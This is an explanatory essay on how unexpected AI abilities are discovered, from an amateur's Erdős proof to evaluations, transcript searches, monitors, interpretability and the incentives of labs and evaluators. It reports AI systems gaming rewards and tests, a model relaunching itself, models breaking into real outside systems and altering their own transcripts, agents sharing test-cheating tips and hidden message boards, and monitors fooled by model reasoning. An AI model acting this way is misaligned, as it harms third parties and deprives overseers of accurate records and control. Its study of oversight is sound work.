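Since 2025, amateurs have been giving chatbots open mathematical problems to see what happens. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* details the case of Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics.

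The problem is number 1196 on a website of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(n × ln n) for every member n. In 2022, Jared Lichtman of Stanford University proved that the set of all prime numbers has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Erdős also guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too but got stuck.

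One Monday in April 2026, Price pasted the problem into GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing any of this history. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price thought the proof looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised it was special and told the experts.

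Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that there seemed to have been "some kind of mental block". The model instead used a formula well known in related areas of mathematics. Its write-up was poor, and Lichtman said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Price could get the proof with one prompt but couldn't have established its importance alone.

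OpenAI trains its models to do mathematics, so this ability isn't fully unplanned, but it still shows how a specific thing that a public model can do may stay unknown until somebody asks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in March, about a month before Price gave it the problem, and Price might just as easily have picked a different one that afternoon.

OpenAI has since posed many of the problems itself. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the company timed a proof of another famous conjecture, about covering networks with loops, to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that 63% of these results were full solutions, and that each result took an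 average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

At that price, a company can work through a list of problems. Mathematicians have spent decades writing down the ones they can't solve, but no one has a similar list of unplanned abilities.

### What gave the surprises away

Published papers seldom describe the moment a researcher noticed something odd. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. Many describe a program exploiting a loophole rather than gaining a useful ability, but they help show what prompted people to investigate.

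In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn used a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. He gave it two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons. If each pair can share any one of three colours, two pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, which Krenn took to be the limit.

When Krenn came back a week later, the program had reported a design with ten. He spent a few days discussing it with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, before he understood it. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open at once. This gave the photons another way to be linked. Leonard Mandel's group had used the trick in an experiment in 1991, but Krenn had never heard of it, and nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement. He and his colleagues published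 the idea in 2017. Krenn had noticed the anomaly within a week because he had a specific number in mind and the program's answer was higher.

Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game from 1987. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, so a success rate of 40% was startling. The team looked at the recorded games and found that the program never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then kept changing appearance at random, and eventually one next to the player looked like the Oracle. The software that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

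That loophole had been in the researchers' version of the game since 2020, and Klissarov's paper dates from 2024. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier programs hadn't found it, probably because they explored less well. A weakness in a popular test can evidently go unnoticed for about four years, until a more capable program finds it.

Jakob Foerster and his colleagues trained programs to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as they had hoped. But the programs had learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the battles, because the rewards showed no sign of it.

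An automated research system called The AI Scientist edited its own code so that it kept relaunching itself until it crashed, which was hard for its researchers to overlook. Anthropic's testers had only a single remark to notice. They had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a pile of unrelated documents to see whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model found it and added that somebody might have put it there as a joke or a test. A program that only checked for the right sentence would have recorded a success and missed the remark.

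All 26 accounts describe surprises that somebody noticed. If Foerster's team had accepted the rising rewards without looking further, the StarCraft case would not be among them.

### Running the old models again

Each of these delay estimates can be no more accurate than its starting date, which researchers can often improve through retrospective testing. They choose a task that shows the new ability, then run it on older and older models, with the same prompt and passing score, until one fails. If a model from June passes and the one from the previous December fails, the ability probably first appeared between those dates.

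Old models are useful test subjects because, without web access, they can't have memorised a solution published after their training ended. Problem 1196 could therefore be a fair test of GPT-5.4's predecessors.

A failure may again mean only that the prompt was wrong. An old model might also succeed only occasionally. If it solved problem 1196 in one of every 20 attempts on average, a tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. At 80 minutes each, those attempts would take about 79 hours of running time for one problem and one model.

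An old model can also be tested for a newly found ability only if somebody has kept it. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer test it for anything new. Kojima and colleagues had already tried their prompt on it and on GPT-2. The Veo paper's comparison with Veo 2 is another useful test of an older model, although its purpose was to show how fast the models were improving.

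Larger retrospective studies usually measure general ability rather than particular skills. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) groups models by half-year, starting in 2023, takes eight from each group, including weaker ones, and estimates an overall capability score for each model. The same models would be ideal for dating a newly discovered skill, if someone tested each of them for it.

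Companies have a practical reason to test their old models with new techniques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered after a model's release may show that the model was released without sufficient safeguards. These tests would show a company which of its products are affected.

### The delays side by side

| Ability | Model available from | First recognition | Delay | Found by | Older models |
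|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking sentiment with one number | Unknown | By 6 April 2017 | Probably weeks | Its developers | Unknown |
| Web pages, GPT-3 | May 2020 (paper), June 2020 (first outside users) | July 2020 | 1 to 2 months | A user | Unknown |
| Written-out reasoning, GPT-3 | May 2020 | July 2020 | 2 months, or 20 to 24 to general recognition | Game players | Absent from GPT-2, as far as tested |
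| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18 September 2023 | The same day | Hours | A user | Weaker in ChatGPT, probably similar in GPT-4 |
| Locating photographs, o3 | 16 April 2025 | Within 10 days | Days | Users | Present, but less good |
| Visual tasks, Veo 3 | May 2025 (announced), July 2025 (released) | By September 2025 | 2 to 4 months at most | Its developers | Weaker in Veo 2 |
| Hacking, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | Before then | None after release | Its developers | Weaker |
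| Proof of Erdős problem 1196, GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | April 2026 | About 1 month | An amateur | Unknown |

Users found an ability within days when one prompt could produce a striking result that they could check themselves. The chess engine Stockfish can be used to test whether a model can play chess, and photographers know where they took their pictures. It also helped that some users already had a test. Slatton had failed to get good chess out of GPT-4, so he only had to try again when a new model appeared.

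The abilities that took months to find needed either an unusual way of asking or a patient comparison of many examples. Written-out reasoning needed both, since users had to discover how to ask for it and researchers then had to show that it worked in general. For the visual tasks, somebody had to think of asking a video generator to solve a maze.

The delay can vary greatly depending on which model it is measured from. The chess ability was found within hours of the release of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the delay was at least six months if GPT-4 could already play that well. The maze-solving delay is four months at most, but about nine when measured from Veo 2. Several of the "unknown" entries in the last column might vary in a similar way.

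Apart from the sentiment finding, whose start date is uncertain, every ability in the table was first recognised within about four months of the model's announcement or release. That looks very quick compared with the median of three years for a security flaw in software, but the table leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet and favours discoveries that get attention. For example, it would probably omit a slight ability to guess a writer's age, even if someone had noticed it.

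Most of the models are also too new to show a long delay. Only three of them, the Amazon review network, GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had existed for three years by December 2026. If o3 has an ability that takes three years to find, nobody will know about it until April 2028.

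## What tests, logs and monitors can pick up

Most of the users who found these abilities were just trying things out. A developer can search more methodically, but each method can miss some abilities. A planned test reveals only the abilities somebody thought to test for. A stored transcript, the record of one model run, may show an ability nobody had thought of, but somebody has to read it. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it works, which may reveal an ability the model has never displayed.

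### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a developer can see which scores have risen since the last model. This works well for abilities that researchers have already identified, and it also helps with retrospective testing. But benchmarks miss abilities that their questions don't require. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed GPT-3's ability to write out its reasoning.

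A benchmark also stops being useful once models can do nearly everything on it. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 succeeded on some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit without writing harder tasks, although the results looked roughly in line with the existing trend (METR, 2026).

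Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research also seem to have reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name.

More benchmarks don't necessarily help. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and still called its assessment preliminary.

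METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two months later, used extensive private data to review more fully the models Anthropic had in July. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both organisations were watching for the ability to automate research. If they can't be sure when a model crossed a threshold set in advance, they will do worse at noticing an ability nobody has thought of.

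### Experts and automated explorers

Red-teamers try to make a model do something harmful or unexpected. Their big advantage over a benchmark is that they can change the question when they get an odd answer.

Testers can also give a model open-ended tasks and watch how it handles them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists eight such tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. On a research task of this kind, METR noticed that Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, a weakness that a single score would probably not have shown.

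A few experts can try only so much in a few days. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model do the exploring instead. Their program repeats four steps:

1. One model, called the scientist, invents a type of task, with instructions, examples and a way of marking the answers.
2. Another model, called the subject, attempts the task.
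3. The program compares the task with similar ones from earlier rounds and keeps it if a model judges it to be interestingly new.
4. The scientist gets some of the earlier tasks and results to build on, and invents another.

The same model can fill both roles. Lu and colleagues tested the program on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. People who checked the automated marking mostly agreed with it.

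A small team would struggle to write that many tasks by hand, and the program doesn't need anyone to name an ability first. But a scientist model can test only the tasks it generates, and it may be no more likely than a human tester to try something as unusual as asking a cartoon wolf to do arithmetic. A model that tests itself may also grade its own answers inaccurately in the areas where it is weakest. To find out whether such programs help people notice abilities sooner, researchers could run one on an old model and see how quickly it finds an ability that took users months to find.

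*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a more orderly approach, in which a model divides a subject such as mathematics into many skills and writes problems for each. The program tests some of the skills and estimates performance on the rest from results on similar ones. This covers the subject more evenly, but somebody has to choose the subject, so the program is less likely to find a completely unexpected kind of ability.

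### Transcripts nobody had read

People can search stored transcripts for things nobody thought to look for when the model ran. A transcript may also show when the model first displayed an ability.

In 2026, Anthropic's records provided a rare measurement of how long a clear signal can remain unread in storage. The measurement covers how long the company took to notice its Claude models' conduct, rather than a new ability. Anthropic already knew the models could break into computers, because the tests in question measured how well they did it, but it didn't know that in a few runs they had entered real systems belonging to outside organisations.

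Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew about it.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

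Like Bode's search for old sightings of Uranus, this search was incomplete. It missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic found the incident in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The transcript that recorded it was in a batch the search had left out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

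| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Incident in January | Anthropic finds it in August | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest incident in April | Anthropic finds it on 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Anthropic starts searching, 23 July | 2 days |
| Start of the search | Three incidents found, 24 July | 1 day |

(The first two rows are ranges because Anthropic gave only the month of each incident.)

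Nearly all of the delay came before anyone started looking. Anthropic had no reason to search until a competitor announced a similar problem. It then took a day to find evidence that had been in its records for about three months or more, using tools it already had in April. The fourth incident surfaced because an outside organisation was going to see the transcripts.

The wait would probably have been longer without OpenAI's disclosure, though nobody can say by how much. The victims were unlikely to end it. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations in it, and neither had noticed anything.

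The delay occurred partly because Anthropic checked only some of its records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had slightly more than a 50% chance of missing all six.

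People couldn't read every transcript either. At one minute per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year, 481 million transcripts would take one person about 4,000 years, and the 9.2 million flagged ones would take 77 years. One minute is far too short for the runs that mattered, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

An unplanned ability would probably be harder to find in the same records than a web address, because nobody can write a filter for an ability they haven't thought of. Once somebody announces the ability elsewhere, a company with good records might find earlier examples of it within days.

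### Working out what a transcript means

Anthropic took much longer to understand the transcripts than to find them. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models seemed to have believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation about six weeks later, on 9 September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

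By then its researchers had tried resampling, which means restarting a model partway through a transcript with the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

Reading a model's output closely can sometimes catch a problem much sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to impress whoever graded its work, and went back to a copy from three days earlier. The problem was a tendency, not an ability, but it shows that a reader can learn something from an odd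 detail that doesn't affect the score.

### Alarms

A live monitor checks a model's actions as the model runs, and can alert someone or block an action. The runs in these incidents lasted for hours, so a working monitor could have cut a delay of months to less than a day.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had found in July. Its new monitors for blocking actions caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity filters in Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three, and the filters for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Some of these results probably overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic built the newest ones after learning about the incidents.

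Another new set of monitors read a model's written reasoning after a run. They caught two of the incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the model had received during the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to treat the results as evidence that the system was real. A monitor might therefore do better if it were given less of the model's explanation.

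A monitor that looked for an admission of wrongdoing would also have found very little in the January incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, while 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else.

A monitor also has to be running to detect anything. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which says that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the breach had it been running at the time. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a similar lapse, in which a gap in one of Anthropic's filters went unnoticed for eleven months.

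Even when a monitor works, people may not believe it. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The molecular biologists Dunbar studied had reacted to surprising results in much the same way.

The records may also be unreliable. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. Henry reports that the models had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes METR found were all small, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

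Live monitors can miss unplanned abilities mainly because their designers choose what to flag. A monitor built to detect break-ins would not have flagged a language model for playing good chess. A developer could instead flag anything unlike the model's past behaviour, but users often make strange requests, so most of the flags would probably be useless.

### How far an outside review trusts the results

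In October 2026, METR assessed how much confidence this monitoring and testing justified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR staff began to receive that month, and called their review relatively lightweight.

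Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

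Jurkovic and colleagues assessed how models behave, but their conclusion depends on knowing what the models can do. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, an unnoticed ability could make the conclusion wrong. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

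### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. In 2017, OpenAI researchers doing this kind of work discovered that one number tracked the sentiment of a review. Interpretability is the only method here that might reveal an ability before a model first displays it, as with the small blue circles in Park and colleagues' image generator.

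A large model computes far more numbers, called activations, than anyone could inspect. In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.), which describes a way to turn activations into sentences. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a set of activations and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about what the original model was computing.

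Some of the descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation, which the model could infer from the conversation. Users seldom remark on such a subtle skill, and the method revealed it without anyone asking the model to guess. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method also showed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. This is important because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

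Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than the alternatives tested. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions of what the model is doing, and fluent descriptions are easy to believe, so the team checked its main findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the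 main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Written reasoning may become a poorer guide to how models solve problems. GPT-3 needed to write out its steps to solve many problems, so anyone who saw it succeed at one of these could also see how it did so. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported a decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. A newer model may therefore display an ability while showing its user much less of how it reached the answer.

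Reading a model's activations also has weaknesses. Henry, who builds detectors for particular concepts, says they show whether a concept is present but not how the model will use it. He cites a 2021 study in which a number inside a language model seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers tried a different set of texts. Other researchers made a detector miss everything it was meant to catch, though they needed access to the detector or control over the model's training.

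Like a benchmark, a detector for a named concept requires somebody to choose what to look for. Translating activations into text is more promising for finding unplanned abilities, since the descriptions can include things nobody asked about. But it produces far more text than people can read, so a developer has to choose which activations to translate and which descriptions to check.

A company that keeps the transcript of a past run and the model can recompute the activations, so it doesn't need to store them all. After the Hugging Face breach, METR had transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none.

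## Who is placed to notice, and what they gain or lose by it

Each group that might notice an unplanned ability has different access to the model and different reasons to speak up or keep quiet. METR could read transcripts of the Hugging Face breach but couldn't run the main model involved. Game players in 2020 could run GPT-3 as often as they liked but saw none of OpenAI's records.

| Group | What it sees | What it can test | What it gains by reporting | What it risks |
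|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Models in training and internal use, transcripts, activations | Almost anything, if there is time | Credit, or a safer release | Delaying a product, trouble with managers |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | A few chosen questions, for weeks or months | Reputation | Future access |
| Deployers | Their own product's records | The model inside their own setup | A better product | Giving competitors an idea, or worrying customers |
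| Ordinary users | Their own conversations | Anything they can type | Attention | Very little |
| Academics | Public models, often older ones | Careful comparisons | A publication | Months of work on a model that is soon out of date |
| Governments | Company reports and the results of their own tests | Whatever agreements or laws allow | Public safety | Cooperation, where it is voluntary |

### The first people to use a model

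Companies use new models internally, for coding and research, before the public can use them. During this internal deployment, staff are usually the only people who can notice an unplanned capability. They can compare saved copies of the model from training and read records of what it did. Anthropic's staff recognised Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill at this stage.

But there are far fewer staff than users, and they have jobs to do. If they use a model mainly to fix code, they will mostly see its ability to fix code.

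Once a model is public, staff can also search its users' conversations. OpenAI has AI judges look through stored ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then check whether the model did something wrong. Conversations where the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. This is a sensible way to find problems nobody has named, but it will mostly miss useful new abilities, because a user who discovers one is usually pleased.

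### From a staff member's suspicion to a public report

Staff who notice something still have to get their managers to act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the representatives wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but if it is right, the people best placed to notice a problem did notice it, and executives put the release schedule first.

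OpenAI was also slow to tell the public about what it now calls the "wiki incident". On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used the site to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), one of the wiki's moderators had seen the posts in June.

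Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff or discouraged an investigation, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the posts.

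On 16 September, OpenAI published a standard of its own. Any employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers or users intended. The safety and alignment teams then sort the cases into three groups. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the targets:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure go public within six business days.
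- Cases that need a minor investigation go public within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, take longer.

An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Legal and security obligations can still delay publication of the details.

The most useful part of the framework is a promise, quoted in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026), to publish whether or not OpenAI has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. Scientists often delay reporting an anomaly because they can't explain it, as Lewis Thomas did when his rabbits' ears went floppy and he didn't yet understand what had happened to the cartilage. A rule that lets people report a behaviour before they understand it could remove much of that delay.

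OpenAI released six cases along with the framework. In one, a model that had to cite a source for data about a lake tried to upload the data to the internet and cite its own upload. In another, which is the closest of the six to an unplanned ability, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board. OpenAI warned that such messages can "unintentionally enhance capabilities", because a group of models sharing answers can do things that a single model can't.

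The dates of these cases don't quite fit together. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed "in the last six months", which would be since mid-March. But Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to observe something its own model had done, and the public waited about eleven. (OpenAI may just have been loose with its wording.)

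The new deadlines don't affect how long it takes an employee to flag something, because the process begins only then. The framework is for misbehaviour, so an employee who found that a model could do something new and harmless would have no particular reason to use the process.

### Three dismissals

Two weeks after OpenAI published the framework, news broke that it had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

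OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't published the details. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

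Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak has said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". According to the letter, policies for the investigation were still being written while he worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

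Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked; she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

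Constantin also relays a report that OpenAI checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Neither side's statement settles this. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Outsiders can't judge this dispute without the evidence OpenAI says it has. A company with valuable secrets may have good reason to fire people for mishandling information, but it could also use that charge as a pretext for getting rid of awkward employees. Whichever account is true, an employee who has seen something odd and isn't sure of the rules may now decide not to mention it to an evaluator. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening, but they are not neutral, and nobody has published a survey of the people who still work at OpenAI.

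### Evaluators who arrive late

Outside evaluators have fewer reasons to protect a product launch, but until recently companies often brought them in only shortly before release, to test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

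Apollo would benefit from the earlier access it recommends, since it is one of the organisations a company might invite in, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. Earlier access also has some precedent. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that red-teamers tested versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training for several months before its release.

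On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study models during training, testing and internal deployment, within agreed limits on what they can see. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of its models' behaviour.

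This is much better than a few days with a finished model, but it is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but makes the same complaint. He says OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a separate commitment, the White House Accord, and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

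Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits of its work. This should help readers of the eventual reports, because a report of no findings would mean little if nobody knew what the evaluators had been unable to see.

Both teams are looking for specific behaviors. Apollo wants to know whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If either team finds an unplanned ability, it will probably be by accident, as when Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

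Evaluators also have to decide whom to tell first. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the organization to warning a developer before the public when the warning is likely to reduce harm, but leaves it free to publish. Warning the developer first may mean that an ability takes longer to become widely known, but a short delay is reasonable when criminals could use the ability.

### What a discovery costs the company

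Companies have a commercial reason to find and publicise impressive abilities. OpenAI timed its proof of a famous conjecture to coincide with a model's full public release. But a team that recognises a dangerous ability the week before a launch may have to postpone it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy models that are very capable in certain areas, such as AI self-improvement, until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

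Acting on a discovery can set a company's work back substantially. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run while it worked on safeguards. Its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI was responding to the models' behaviour rather than to a new ability, but the pauses are still good evidence that a company will sometimes accept such delays. They also show why a manager might prefer not to hear bad news.

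Disclosing a dangerous capability can also help a developer sell its model. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, it also showed potential customers how capable the model was. This makes honest warnings harder to believe. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI published a candid report about an internal model it had taken offline to build new safeguards, but kept the report off its main account for fear that it would look like hype.

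Companies are more likely to fail by not looking very hard for dangerous abilities than by hiding ones they have recognised, and none of these cases shows a company doing the latter. A company that runs fewer open-ended tests has fewer awkward findings to act on, without anyone having to lie. The executives' reported answer about shipping on time fits this pattern better than it fits a cover-up.

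Developers also have a commercial reason to look for unplanned abilities before release. An ability that users, journalists or criminals discover afterwards can cost a developer far more than a two-week pause. But that cost is uncertain and comes later, while missing a launch date costs money immediately.

### How a deployer's setup can hide an ability

A hospital or software firm that builds on someone else's model sees it handle real work, which evaluators rarely see. But it uses the model only through its own prompts, tools and working habits, which can hide most of what the model can do.

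In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders marked the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone, given a carefully written prompt, had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

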